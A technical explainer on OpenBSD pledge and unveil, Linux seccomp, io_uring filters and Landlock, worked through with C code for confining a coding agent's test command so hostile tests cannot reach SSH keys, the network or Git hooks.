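By default, a program started through exec inherits neither restriction. A process that has promised `exec` can start another program, which starts without a pledge and, in the manual page's words, "hopefully makes a new pledge soon". The whole file system is also visible to the new program again. An attacker who takes over a process that kept `exec` can recover the lost authority by starting a shell, unless the unveil list leaves no suitable program to execute.

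By default, a program's pledge does not carry over to the programs it executes, which suits self-confinement. A shell's developers cannot know what each command will need, and if the restrictions carried over, a shell without `inet` would break every network program that its user started. Instead, each program declares its own needs after it starts. According to the unveil manual page, the call is meant to protect the program whose developer designed its restrictions, and removing parts of the file system from arbitrary programs is dangerous.

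A parent can override the default for promises, but not for paths, by passing a second list, called execpromises, as pledge's second argument. The kernel applies this list when the process executes a new program. If the program file has the set-user-ID bit, exec fails. Linux's no_new_privs instead lets such a program start without the extra privilege.

A program that starts under an execpromises list may then call pledge with promises that the list doesn't include. Normally that call fails, and many programs then exit. If the parent includes `error` in the list, the kernel ignores the extra promises and reports success.

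Execpromises cover the network part of Ana's policy for `make test`. An example in the RubyDoc.info documentation for a Ruby pledge library sets them to `stdio rpath wpath cpath`, which lets child programs read and write files but not use the network. Ana's launcher would have to add at least `proc` and `exec`, because `make` starts compilers and tests. Execpromises can only shrink, so those programs would have the same limits. Tests that start a web server on Ana's own machine would fail, because `inet` covers both local and remote addresses.

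The policy does not limit which paths a test can use. A hostile test could read Ana's SSH keys and overwrite her photographs, because `rpath`, `wpath` and `cpath` apply wherever she has permission. It could not send the keys out itself, but it could copy them into a project file that she later publishes. It could also add a command to her shell start-up file, and that command would run without restrictions at her next login. An unveil list would prevent all of this, but under the documented rule the list disappears when the launcher executes `make`.

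Beck's 2018 slides acknowledge the gap, describing execpromises as not yet easy to use and in need of combining with unveil. He hoped for a command named `pledge` that would take a list of paths, a list of promises and a program to run, and he gave `make build` as a possible use. The third-party launcher described in *UNVEILRO(1)* does part of this. It runs unmodified commands with a read-only view of the disk, except that they can write in `/dev` and create files in `/tmp`. Its manual page does not recommend it for programs that call pledge or unveil themselves.

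### Tunney's wrapper for Linux commands

Justine Tunney reimplemented pledge's promises on Linux with seccomp and later added unveil using Landlock (*Porting OpenBSD pledge() to Linux*, 2022). Programs can call these versions directly. Tunney also wrote `pledge.com`, a launcher much like the one Beck wanted, which applies them to programs that weren't written to use pledge. For example, a user can run `ls` with the promises `stdio rpath` and only the current directory visible. The launcher needs no root privileges and adds a few microseconds to startup time.

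Tunney found a way to drop some start-up permissions after a program has loaded. Loading shared libraries requires permission to make memory executable, so the wrapper grants this permission temporarily. It also inserts into the program a small library that calls pledge again during initialisation and withdraws any permissions the user did not ask for.

Unlike OpenBSD's pledge, the port makes forbidden calls fail with EPERM instead of killing the process. It also has no separate execpromises list, but the Linux restrictions survive exec. Ana could unveil her project for reading and writing, unveil the system directories for reading and executing, and leave out `inet`. The limits would therefore also apply to the compiler and the tests. She would probably have to add promises one by one until everything ran.

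Restricted programs can still see details such as the size of any file. If the kernel lacks seccomp or Landlock, the wrapper starts the command anyway, without that protection, so a careful user has to check for both first. Tunney worked from OpenBSD's manual page, not its kernel source, and had only really tested the port on console programs.

### How many programs use them

De Raadt waited to commit pledge until about 50 programs used it in patches that a few developers were sharing. In less than a year after that, nearly all of the base system used it. Unveil spread more slowly. Beck counted about 40 programs using it in 2018, shortly before it first appeared in OpenBSD 6.4. Slides by isopenbsdsecu.re give 77 for OpenBSD 6.6, released in 2019.

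Bluhm's 2023 count covered running processes, of which 86% used pledge and 39% used unveil. It is not comparable with a count of programs in the source code. OpenBSD's time server, for example, runs as three processes and so counts three times, while a program that nobody has started does not count at all. Hansteen (2026) reported in the OpenBSD Journal that in November 2026 the developers gave the process monitor `top` an option that shows which processes use pledge, unveil and chroot, so users can now check their own machines.

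None of these figures measures how much authority the programs gave up. In December 2019, isopenbsdsecu.re searched OpenBSD's source and found 29 pledges that combined internet access with permission to write or create files. That count somewhat overstates the problem, because the search left out only lines that themselves mentioned unveil. It still listed `ftp` and `bgpctl`, which Beck had already named among the unveiled programs.

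Large programs developed outside OpenBSD are harder to confine. Firefox on OpenBSD has used pledge by default since May 2018 and unveil since December 2019. In a 2022 talk, Landry Breuil, who worked on its sandbox, said the sandbox just works but its promises are somewhat wide, because Firefox's developers did not design the code for sandboxing from the start. The reviewer at isopenbsdsecu.re writes that Firefox's pledges allow pretty much everything.

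### Coarse promises or fine filters

The Linux kernel developer Kees Cook (2015) objected in *evolution of seccomp* that pledge was not a new idea. He argued that it did what seccomp already did, but less precisely, and that a library could reproduce it by sorting Linux's system calls into categories. De Raadt had promoted pledge as an alternative to optional security, but Cook pointed out that pledge is optional too, because programs can run without calling it.

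Cook is right that nothing forces a program to pledge. Commenters on his post replied that de Raadt instead meant that users cannot switch off a pledge inside a program, as they can SELinux when it causes trouble. That answer holds for `file` and `ping`, whose developers want them confined. It does not help against a hostile test, whose author has no reason to add a pledge.

The usual reply to the criticism that pledge is imprecise is that programmers use it because it is coarse. Cook partly conceded this, noting that only a few Linux programs, such as Chrome and the file server `vsftpd`, had used seccomp, arguably because it is so detailed. OpenBSD's developers control the source of their whole base system, which could also explain why pledge spread. But they had the same control when they offered systrace, and only one program used it. The comparison is imperfect, since systrace could also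 take its policy from outside the program, but it supports the view that pledge spread because its categories are broad.

In a comment on Cook's post, djm gives maintenance as a further reason. If an update to the C library makes a function use a new system call, a program with its own exact filter may break. OpenBSD develops its kernel and C library together, so its developers can keep the meaning of `stdio` stable. Tunney's Linux port lacks that coordination, so the promises a program needs can vary with the C library. To fetch a web page with `curl`, the wrapper needs four promises on Alpine Linux but seven on Ubuntu, whose C library handles name lookups differently. The seven include permission to send and receive file descriptors.

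Another advantage of seccomp, according to Cook, is that a launcher can install a filter for a program that has never been adapted to use one. This matters more for a coding agent than precision does.

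## How seccomp filters system calls

A seccomp filter is a small program that the Linux kernel runs whenever a confined process makes a system call, to determine whether to carry out the call. For example, a launcher can install a filter in a child process just before the child executes `make`, and neither `make` nor any process it starts can remove the filter.

### From four permitted calls to a programmable filter

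Linux gained seccomp, short for "secure computing", in 2005. It had one fixed policy, now called strict mode. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, a thread in strict mode may read and write through descriptors already open, exit, and return from a signal handler. (A thread is one of the sequences of instructions a process can run side by side in the same memory.) Any other system call ends the thread.

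Strict mode suits a program that receives untrusted bytecode through a pipe, does calculations and writes back the answer. Few programs work that way, so Chromium needed a thousand lines of assembly code to forward its other system calls.

A second mode, in which the process supplies its own rules, followed in 2012. The copyright lines in *linux/kernel/seccomp.c* credit Andrea Arcangeli for the work in 2004 and 2005 and Will Drewry of Google for the work in 2012. Strict mode still exists, but Cook (2026) called it "kinda deprecated" and said nothing new should use it, in a June mailing-list reply to a developer who wanted to combine the two modes. A process that already has a filter can't switch to strict mode, so programs that rely on strict mode fail inside Docker containers, which have a filter by default, and would also fail under Ana's launcher.

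### One system call, step by step

Suppose one of Ana's tests tries to contact a server. It first has to create a socket, so it calls `socket(AF_INET, SOCK_STREAM, 0)`, where `AF_INET` stands for version 4 of the internet protocol. The C library places the number of the system call and its three arguments in processor registers and transfers control to the kernel. Because the thread has a filter, the kernel prepares a read-only record with four kinds of information:

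- the number of the system call
- a code for the processor architecture, which tells the filter how to interpret that number
- the instruction pointer, which is the address of the machine instruction that made the call
- six argument values of 64 bits each, of which `socket` uses three

The kernel then runs the filter on this record. Filters use the bytecode of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which programs like `tcpdump` use to select network packets. A filter can load four bytes at a time from the record, compare them with constants, jump forward and return a value. It can have up to 4,096 instructions, and the kernel validates it before accepting it. Kees Cook points out that such programs always halt, so a filter can't hang the kernel.

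The filter's return value contains a verdict and, for some verdicts, a number such as an error code. The table lists the verdicts from highest to lowest precedence.

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| kill process | ends the whole process without running the call |
| kill thread | ends only the calling thread, which may leave the rest of the process in a corrupt state |
| trap | skips the call and sends the thread a SIGSYS signal, which the program can handle |
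| error | skips the call and returns the filter's error code |
| user notification | passes the call to a supervising process |
| trace | passes the call to an attached debugger, or fails it if there is none |
| log | records the call and runs it |
| allow | runs the call |

A process can install more filters if its existing ones allow the system calls needed to do so. The kernel runs every filter on each system call, starting with the newest, and takes the highest-precedence action they return. If the launcher's filter returns an error for `socket` and a hostile test adds a filter that allows everything, `socket` still fails. A web browser started by the test suite can add a stricter filter to the launcher's. Each additional filter makes every system call a little slower.

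An unprivileged process must set `no_new_privs` before it installs a filter. Filters survive exec, and child processes inherit them, so the launcher's filter also applies to the compiler and each test. That filter must permit exec, or `make` could not start. Ana can check a running process's seccomp mode on the Seccomp line of its `/proc/<pid>/status` file.

### A filter for the test command

The following filter covers the network part of Ana's policy on an ordinary 64-bit PC. It is adapted from the sample program in the manual page. The last two numbers in each `BPF_JUMP` line are how many instructions to skip if the comparison is true and how many to skip if it is false.

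```c
struct sock_filter filter[] = {
	/* 0: load the architecture */
	BPF_STMT(BPF_LD | BPF_W | BPF_ABS,
	    offsetof(struct seccomp_data, arch)),
	/* 1: not x86-64? go to 10 */
	BPF_JUMP(BPF_JMP | BPF_JEQ | BPF_K, AUDIT_ARCH_X86_64, 0, 8),
	/* 2: load the system call number */
	BPF_STMT(BPF_LD | BPF_W | BPF_ABS,
	    offsetof(struct seccomp_data, nr)),
	/* 3: a number from the x32 convention? go to 10 */
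	BPF_JUMP(BPF_JMP | BPF_JGT | BPF_K, 0x3fffffff, 6, 0),
	/* 4: io_uring_setup? go to 8 */
	BPF_JUMP(BPF_JMP | BPF_JEQ | BPF_K, __NR_io_uring_setup, 3, 0),
	/* 5: not socket? go to 9 */
	BPF_JUMP(BPF_JMP | BPF_JEQ | BPF_K, __NR_socket, 0, 3),
	/* 6: load the lower half of the first argument */
	BPF_STMT(BPF_LD | BPF_W | BPF_ABS,
	    offsetof(struct seccomp_data, args[0])),
	/* 7: a Unix-domain socket? go to 9 */
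	BPF_JUMP(BPF_JMP | BPF_JEQ | BPF_K, AF_UNIX, 1, 0),
	/* 8: refuse with "operation not permitted" */
	BPF_STMT(BPF_RET | BPF_K, SECCOMP_RET_ERRNO | EPERM),
	/* 9: allow */
	BPF_STMT(BPF_RET | BPF_K, SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW),
	/* 10: kill the process */
	BPF_STMT(BPF_RET | BPF_K, SECCOMP_RET_KILL_PROCESS),
};
```

When the test calls `socket` with `AF_INET`, the filter reaches instruction 8 and the test gets an error. The test framework can then report the failure as usual, which it could not do if the filter killed the process.

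Instructions 1 and 3 are needed because a 64-bit PC can accept system calls under more than one numbering scheme. 32-bit programs use different numbers. The x32 convention, which combines 64-bit registers with 32-bit addresses, shares its architecture code with ordinary 64-bit programs but sets one extra bit in the call number. Without these two checks, a hostile test could create an internet socket using a call number that the filter did not recognise. The checks also make the filter kill any 32-bit program that the tests start.

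Instruction 6 loads only half of the argument because `socket` expects a 32-bit integer and the kernel ignores the rest of the register. The filter's record contains the whole register, so if a filter refused `AF_INET` by comparing all 64 bits, an attacker could get past it by setting a bit in the upper half.

The filter permits only Unix-domain sockets, rather than refusing the two internet families, because the manual strongly recommends listing what to allow. A list of prohibitions must be updated whenever the kernel gains another dangerous call or option. The filter also blocks the sockets that some programs use to get information about network interfaces from the kernel, so Ana may have to add an exception.

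The filter does not affect connections that are already open. If a coding agent forks while connected to its model provider, and the child keeps that descriptor, a test can send data over it with an ordinary `write`. An unconnected internet socket is just as useful to an attacker, since the filter permits `connect`. The launcher has to close both kinds of socket before exec. The test could also receive a connected socket from another process through a Unix-domain socket.

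Tests that start a web server on Ana's own machine will fail, as they did under OpenBSD's execpromises, because a local address also needs an internet socket. Moving the check from `socket` to `connect` would not help, because the program passes `connect` a pointer to the destination address (its location in memory), and the filter cannot read the address stored there.

### Why a filter cannot decide by file name

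A file name is also a pointer argument. When a program calls `openat` to open `/home/ana/photos/cat.jpg`, the filter's record contains a number such as 140,726,000,000,000, which is the address of the path in the program's memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that filters may not follow pointers, so a filter cannot read the name at all. Anderson understates this restriction in writing that a filter can check file names, though not reliably.

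A seccomp filter can tell whether `openat` would open a file for writing, because the program passes the flags as a plain number. It can't tell this for the newer `openat2`, which takes its flags in a structure in memory that the filter can't read.

The kernel's developers had good reason to stop seccomp filters from following pointers, because attackers could get past several earlier tools that did. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) described the mistakes he and his colleagues made while building Janus, a Linux sandbox that checked system calls against a policy. Its kernel module suspended each sensitive call while a separate monitor process examined the call's arguments.

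Suppose the policy allows a program to read only `/tmp/foo`. One thread tries to open that file, and the monitor checks the path and allows the call. But before the kernel reads the path, a second thread overwrites it with `/etc/shadow`, which holds the system's password hashes, so the kernel opens that file instead. Arguments that are plain numbers do not have this weakness, because the kernel copies the registers as soon as the call begins.

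Janus's developers kept paths from being changed after the check by first copying them into kernel memory, which took about a quarter of the module's code. But an unchanged path can still lead to a different file if another process replaces a symbolic link after the check, or moves the program's working directory up a level, which changes where `../../etc/shadow` points. Garfinkel considers three successive rules for restricting symbolic links and finds a way around each.

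Robert Watson, who later helped invent Capsicum, showed how widespread the problem was and summarized the work in Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007). He demonstrated attacks on policies for systrace and for an older toolkit called Generic Software Wrappers, and included commercial virus scanners among the vulnerable products. Their developers had wrongly assumed that a system call is indivisible. A malicious process could easily act between the check and the use, even on a single-processor machine. Watson concluded that such wrappers were a bad idea on conventional systems and pointed to security frameworks built into the kernel. According to Anderson, OpenBSD removed systrace in 2016.

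Seccomp's filters avoid these races because they examine only values that the program can no longer change. A check on files has to happen deeper in the kernel, after the kernel has resolved the path to a file. Linux has security hooks there, and in 2014 Cook experimented with using them to add path lists to seccomp. Landlock, which provides path rules for unprivileged programs, uses the same hooks.

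### Handing a call to a supervisor

Linux 5.0 added a verdict that appears to get around the pointer limit. With user notification, the filter refers a system call to another process, the supervisor, which can read the confined program's memory. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* sets out the procedure:

1. The process that is to be confined installs a filter with a special flag and receives a listening descriptor. It passes this to the supervisor, for example through a Unix-domain socket.
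2. When the filter returns the notification verdict, the kernel suspends the thread. The supervisor reads the call's number and arguments from the listening descriptor.
3. If an argument is a pointer, the supervisor can open the process's memory through `/proc` and read what is there. It then has to confirm that the call is still waiting, because a signal may have interrupted it and the program may have reused the memory.
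4. The supervisor either supplies a result itself or, since Linux 5.5, tells the kernel to continue with the original call.

Container software uses seccomp's user notifications to perform actions that the program inside the container lacks the privilege to perform itself. If the program makes a system call to mount a disk, the supervisor can inspect the call, mount the disk and report success. Since Linux 5.9, the supervisor can also open a file or socket on the program's behalf and place a new descriptor for it in the program.

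The manual page strongly warns against using the mechanism to implement a security policy. If the supervisor approves a path and tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the path from the program's memory again, and another thread may have rewritten it by then, which is the same race that defeated Janus. A supervisor should therefore let a call continue only if some other kernel restriction would stop a harmful version of it.

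A supervisor can avoid that race by never letting a file call continue. It would copy the path once, open the file itself and hand over the descriptor. But it would then look up untrusted paths with Ana's full authority, so it would have to guard against symbolic links, perhaps with `openat2` and RESOLVE_BENEATH. It would also have to open every header and library a compiler requests, which would slow a large build.

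Kernel developers are still working on the race. Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v7 0/8] seccomp*, proposed letting the supervisor redirect a pointer argument to memory that the confined program cannot alter. A program can already do something similar by setting up a sealed buffer before it handles untrusted data. Wang notes that a sandbox that forks and then executes another program has no trusted period in which to do this, and a coding agent's launcher works the same way.

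Cook's *[GIT PULL] seccomp updates for v6.18-rc1* (2025) fixed a race in an option that makes the waiting program ignore non-fatal signals while the supervisor handles its call. The current kernel documentation describes an option that restarts a call if a signal interrupts it before the supervisor has collected the notification. The documentation warns that the signal handler may have changed the memory the arguments point to, so the supervisor has to evaluate the restarted call from scratch.

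### Shrinking the kernel that a program can reach

System call filtering is meant to reduce the amount of kernel code that a program can reach, and the kernel documentation states that it "isn't a sandbox". Linux offers every process a large number of system calls, many of which most programs never use. Each call leads to kernel code that may contain a bug, and an attacker who exploits a kernel bug may be able to take control of the whole machine. File permissions, Landlock rules and the filters themselves would then offer no protection, because the kernel enforces them all. If a filter refuses a call, the attacker can't use that call to reach the code behind it.

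Seccomp can greatly benefit a program that confines itself. For example, once an image decoder has opened its input and output, it may need little more than to read, write, manage memory and exit, so its filter can refuse nearly every other system call. None of the other mechanisms lets a developer restrict system calls so precisely.

A launcher gains less from seccomp. Ana's filter blocks two system calls outright or in part and allows all others, including the many that `make test` will never use. Her launcher could also block calls for mounting disks, loading kernel modules or controlling other processes with the debugging call `ptrace`, since an ordinary build needs none of them. To go much further, Ana would need to know which calls the compiler, the language runtime and the project's tests will make.

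Developers can produce the list of calls automatically. The log verdict, available since Linux 4.14, lets every call through and records it, so a developer can run a program, collect the calls it makes and allow those in the final filter. The recording misses any call that the program didn't make during that run. If the code that handles a full disk needs one of those calls, the program may fail months later in a way that is hard to trace. A tool can instead search the program's code for calls it might make, which catches the rare cases but also includes calls from library functions that the program never runs.

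For a coding agent, recording has a more serious flaw. Hostile code that runs during the recording adds its own calls to the list.

### Keeping a filter up to date

A library update can break a seccomp filter. In glibc, the usual C library on Linux, the `open` function made the `open` system call until version 2.26, when it switched to `openat`. After that update, a filter that allowed `open` but not `openat` would have stopped programs from opening files, and a filter that refused only `open` would no longer have stopped them.

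Library functions can also make different system calls on different processor architectures, and a function's name doesn't always match the call it makes. For example, `fork` makes the system call `clone`, and `exit` makes `exit_group`. Programs usually read the clock through code that the kernel maps into their memory, which makes no system call and so isn't affected by filters. On some machines that code falls back to a real system call, so a filter that works on the developer's laptop can fail elsewhere. The libseccomp library generates the bytecode so that developers don't have to write jumps by hand, but they still have to choose which calls to allow.

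Refusing a call can also make a program less safe. Garfinkel found several common FreeBSD server programs that did not check whether their call to drop root privileges had succeeded. If a sandbox refused that call, they would keep running as root. The no_new_privs flag protects set-user-ID programs from this, but a server that starts as root and installs its own filter still has to allow the call. Garfinkel also describes Solaris programs that hung because the sandbox could return only the error code for an interrupted call, so they retried indefinitely.

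Seccomp itself has changed little recently. Cook's *[GIT PULL] seccomp update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) contains a single change, to a self-test. A change elsewhere in the kernel matters more to people who write filters.

### io_uring

io_uring is a Linux interface for programs that perform many input and output operations. The program places requests in a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel works through them. The requests include opening files, creating sockets and sending data. Because the program does not make a separate system call for each one, seccomp can't filter them individually. As LWN reported in January 2026, a program that runs under seccomp but may use io_uring almost certainly has a way to bypass its sandbox.

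Instruction 4 in Ana's filter closes this gap by refusing `io_uring_setup`, the call that creates a queue. Without it, a test that could not call `socket` could get the same internet socket through io_uring. The launcher also has to close any queue it has already created, since the filter applies only to new ones. Axboe (2026) acknowledged in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* that tools such as Docker could do little except disable io_uring entirely. Programs that depend on io_uring for speed then have to use slower calls, and those without a fallback don't run.

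io_uring already had restrictions of its own, but a program could apply them only to a particular queue, before enabling it. They could allow or forbid a type of operation but could not examine its arguments. A launcher does not create the queues that `make test` will use, so it had no way to apply them.

*[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support* (Axboe, 2026) proposed filters that a process can set for itself and that apply to every queue it creates afterwards. Child processes inherit them, and later filters can only tighten them. Linus Torvalds merged the change on 10 February 2026, for Linux 7.0, according to the *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.h*.

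These filters run after the kernel has copied an operation's data into its own memory, so they can examine some values that a program passes by pointer. They can check the family, type and protocol when a program asks to create a socket, and the path lookup flags, including RESOLVE_BENEATH, when it asks to open a file. Like seccomp, they use classic BPF, because the newer extended BPF requires a privilege that ordinary programs lack.

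On Linux 7.0 or later, Ana's launcher could therefore permit io_uring and still refuse internet sockets requested through it. It would need both filters, because the first checks only system calls and the second only io_uring operations. On older kernels, the launcher would still need to refuse `io_uring_setup`.

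## How Landlock restricts files, ports and local communication

Unlike a seccomp filter, Landlock can let `make test` write in `/home/ana/shop` while blocking writes in `/home/ana/photos`. It is a Linux security module, so it checks a file after the kernel has resolved the path, which avoids the race that defeated Janus. Any process can use Landlock on itself. Landlock can only take access away, so ordinary file permissions still apply.

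Landlock arrived in 2021 with Linux 5.13, according to Phoronix's *Landlock Access Controls Extended To Networking With Linux 6.7*, and at first covered only files. By October 2026, it also covered network ports, local sockets, signals, Linux capabilities and namespaces, as its lead developer, Mickaël Salaün (2026), documents in *Landlock*.

### Naming the rights a ruleset handles

A launcher confines a command with three system calls. The first, `landlock_create_ruleset`, creates an empty ruleset and returns a descriptor for it. The launcher passes this call a list of the rights the ruleset will handle. It can choose from 17 rights for files and directories and four for the network. Reading a file, writing to it, executing it and creating a directory are separate rights.

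Landlock denies a handled right everywhere except where a rule grants it, and does not restrict unhandled rights. If a launcher handles the rights to write, create and remove files but not the right to read them, the sandboxed process can still read every file Ana can read.

Programs have to name the rights because kernels change. The first version of Landlock had no right for truncating files (cutting them short), so a program written for that version could not include a rule granting it. If Landlock denied every right it knew about by default, a kernel update would stop that program from truncating its own files. Because programs name the rights explicitly, a sandbox does not become stricter until the program's developers update it, but an old program also gets no benefit from new kinds of protection.

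The right to move or link files between directories is an exception, because every enforced ruleset denies it unless a rule grants it, even if the program never named that right.

### Adding rules

The second call, `landlock_add_rule`, grants handled rights on one object. For a file rule, the launcher opens a file or directory with the `O_PATH` flag and passes the resulting descriptor along with the rights to grant. The descriptor identifies the object without giving access to its contents. A network rule contains a port number instead of a descriptor.

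A right granted on a directory applies to everything beneath it, including files created later. When a test opens `/home/ana/shop/src/cart.c` for writing, Landlock checks the file and then each directory above it until it finds a rule that grants write access. It finds one at `/home/ana/shop` and allows the call. For `/home/ana/photos/cat.jpg`, it reaches the root without finding such a rule, and the call fails with EACCES. The test needs no rights over `/home` or `/home/ana` to reach the project, because Landlock does not restrict passing through a directory.

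Landlock attaches a rule to the directory itself, not to its name. If a build deletes a directory that has its own rule and creates another with the same name, the new one has only the rights it gets from its parent directories, much as with unveil. A bind mount makes the same directory appear at a second place in the tree, so a rule on the original also works there. OverlayFS, which many container tools use, combines several directories into one. Landlock treats the combined directory as separate from its sources, so a launcher has to put its rules on whichever one the command will use.

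### Restricting the thread

The third call, `landlock_restrict_self`, applies the ruleset to the calling thread. An unprivileged caller must already have `no_new_privs` set. The thread then belongs to a Landlock domain, which no call can remove. Its children inherit the domain, which stays in force when they execute other programs.

By default the call restricts only the thread that makes it. The process's other threads keep their access, and since all the threads share memory, an attacker in the restricted thread could make another thread perform the forbidden operations. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1*, added a way to restrict the whole process at once. A launcher rarely needs it, because a newly forked child has only one thread.

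Landlock also limits the debugging call `ptrace`. A process in a domain may trace only processes in the same domain or in one nested inside it. Without this limit, a hostile test could take over Ana's editor and use its unrestricted access.

### The test command as a ruleset

The following code expresses Ana's policy. It needs Linux 7.2 or later, and it runs in the child process that the launcher has forked.

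```c
#define READ	(LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_FILE | \
		 LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_DIR)
#define RUN	LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_EXECUTE
#define WRITE	(LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_WRITE_FILE | \
		 LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_TRUNCATE)
#define CHANGE	(LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_REG | \
		 LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_DIR | \
		 LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_SYM | \
		 LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_SOCK | \
		 LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_FIFO | \
		 LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REMOVE_FILE | \
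		 LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REMOVE_DIR | \
		 LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REFER)
/* handled, but no rule below grants these */
#define NEVER	(LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_CHAR | \
		 LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_BLOCK | \
		 LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_IOCTL_DEV | \
		 LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_RESOLVE_UNIX)

static void
allow(int ruleset, const char *path, __u64 rights)
{
	struct landlock_path_beneath_attr rule = {
		.allowed_access = rights,
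		.parent_fd = open(path, O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC),
	};

	if (rule.parent_fd == -1 || landlock_add_rule(ruleset,
	    LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &rule, 0))
		err(1, "%s", path);
	close(rule.parent_fd);
}

static void
run_tests(void)
{
	struct landlock_ruleset_attr attr = {
		.handled_access_fs = READ | RUN | WRITE | CHANGE | NEVER,
		.handled_access_net =
		    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_CONNECT_SEND_UDP |
		    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_CONNECT_TCP |
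		    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_BIND_UDP |
		    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_BIND_TCP,
		.scoped =
		    LANDLOCK_SCOPE_ABSTRACT_UNIX_SOCKET |
		    LANDLOCK_SCOPE_SIGNAL,
	};
	int rs = landlock_create_ruleset(&attr, sizeof(attr), 0);

	if (rs == -1)
		err(1, "landlock_create_ruleset");
	allow(rs, "/usr", READ | RUN);
	allow(rs, "/etc", READ);
	allow(rs, "/dev/null", LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_FILE | WRITE);
	allow(rs, "/home/ana/shop", READ | RUN | WRITE | CHANGE);

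	if (prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0) ||
	    landlock_restrict_self(rs, 0))
		err(1, "landlock_restrict_self");
	execlp("make", "make", "test", (char *)NULL);
	err(1, "make");
}
```

Neither `make` nor the compiler has to change, because both still open files by path. The compiler can read `/usr/include/stdio.h` and write object files in the project. The rule for the project directory must also allow execution, because the build puts the compiled test programs there. Ana's SSH keys are unreadable because no rule covers `/home/ana/.ssh`.

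A real project would probably need a few more rules. Many current Linux distributions make `/bin` and `/lib` links into `/usr`, so the rule for `/usr` covers them, but other distributions would need separate rules for these directories. Compilers usually put temporary files in `/tmp`, where this ruleset forbids writing. Instead of allowing writes to `/tmp`, which other programs share, the launcher can set `TMPDIR` to a directory inside the project.

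### Moving and linking files

Because a program's rights to a file depend on the file's location, a confined program could try to gain rights by moving the file or linking to it from elsewhere. Suppose Ana also lets the tests read, but not write, sample data in `/home/ana/data`. A hard link gives an existing file a second name. If a hostile test could link `data/prices.csv` into the project, it could overwrite her data through the new name.

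Landlock refuses to move or link a file if doing so would give the process more rights to the file. The call fails with EXDEV, the same error programs get when they try to move a file to another filesystem, and `mv` responds by copying the file instead. Both directories must also grant the right to move and link files between directories. The destination must allow creating that type of file, and for a move, the source must allow removing it.

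The first version of Landlock could not make this comparison, so it blocked every move from one directory to another. A build that writes a file in a temporary directory and then moves it to its final directory would have failed, even if both directories were inside the project.

Salaün advises developers to put rules on separate directories instead of nesting one rule inside another. For example, a read-only rule for `~/doc` and a read-write rule for `~/tmp` work better than a read-only rule for the home directory and a read-write rule for `~/tmp`. With separate rules, neither directory depends on its parent for any of its rights, so moving one does not change what programs can do in it.

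### The missing deny rule

Ana might want the tests to write anywhere in her project except `/home/ana/shop/.git`, where Git keeps the project's history. That directory also holds hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain points, such as before a commit. If a hostile test added a hook, Git could run it outside the sandbox, with all of Ana's authority, the next time she committed.

Unveil allows such an exception, but within one Landlock ruleset, a rule on a subdirectory can only add to the rights granted on its parent. If she added a rule granting only `READ` on `.git`, a test could still open `.git/hooks/pre-commit` for writing, because Landlock would continue upwards from `.git` and find the rule on `shop` that grants write access.

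She could instead allow writing only in `src`, `tests` and `build`, and reading throughout the project. This would protect `.git`, but the tests could not create a new file or directory at the top level of the project. Only a rule on `shop` could grant that right, and it would also apply to `.git`. The launcher would also have to scan the project before every command to decide which directories to list, and it cannot open a directory that does not exist yet.

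A process can call `landlock_restrict_self` more than once, and each call adds a layer. An operation succeeds only if every layer that handles the right grants it, and a single matching rule is enough for a layer to grant it. A second layer might seem able to remove what the first grants on `.git`.

Stacking rulesets cannot allow new files directly in the project directory, `shop`, while forbidding them in `.git` beneath it. A layer that grants a right on a directory, such as creating files, also grants it on everything beneath that directory. Stacked layers allow an action only where every layer grants the right. If every layer allows new files in `shop`, every layer also allows them in `.git`, and so does the stack. A second layer can restrict new files to `src`, `tests` and `build`, but the first could have done that alone.

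A launcher that needs the exception has to combine Landlock with another mechanism or replace it. For instance, it can give the command a view of the disk in which `.git` is mounted read-only, the approach Codex later took. It must set up the mounts before applying Landlock, because a process with Landlock file restrictions cannot change mounts.

### What layers are for

Layers let developers restrict the same program without having to read each other's policies. If one of Ana's tests runs a program that confines itself with Landlock, that program adds its own layer on top of the launcher's. The new layer can further reduce the program's access but cannot undo the launcher's rules.

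The kernel allows at most 16 layers, after which `landlock_restrict_self` fails with `E2BIG`. A launcher that forks a new child for each command does not use them up, because a child's layer does not affect its parent. A long-lived shell that restricted itself again before every command would reach the limit after 16 commands, or sooner if it had inherited layers. Each new layer must also grant again any access the program still needs among the rights that layer handles. A program that needs `/usr/lib` therefore breaks if the second ruleset omits it, even though the first ruleset lists it.

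### Ports and addresses

Ana's ruleset handles all four of Landlock's network rights and grants none, so the tests cannot use ordinary TCP connections or send UDP packets. A command that needs some network access is harder to restrict precisely, because Landlock's network rules can specify ports but not addresses or domain names.

For example, the tests may start a web server on port 8080 of Ana's machine and connect to it. The launcher can grant the rights to listen on port 8080 and to connect to it, but the right to connect also covers port 8080 on every other machine, including an attacker's. A rule for port 443, which web servers use for encrypted connections, would allow connections to most of the web. A launcher needs an intermediary such as a proxy to let a program choose servers by name.

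Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*, introduced the rights for UDP, which programs use for most host name lookups. Before that, a test without TCP access could still send Ana's files out in UDP packets. A program that only looks up host names now needs rules for TCP port 53, for sending UDP to port 53, and for UDP port 0, which lets the kernel pick a local port for the replies.

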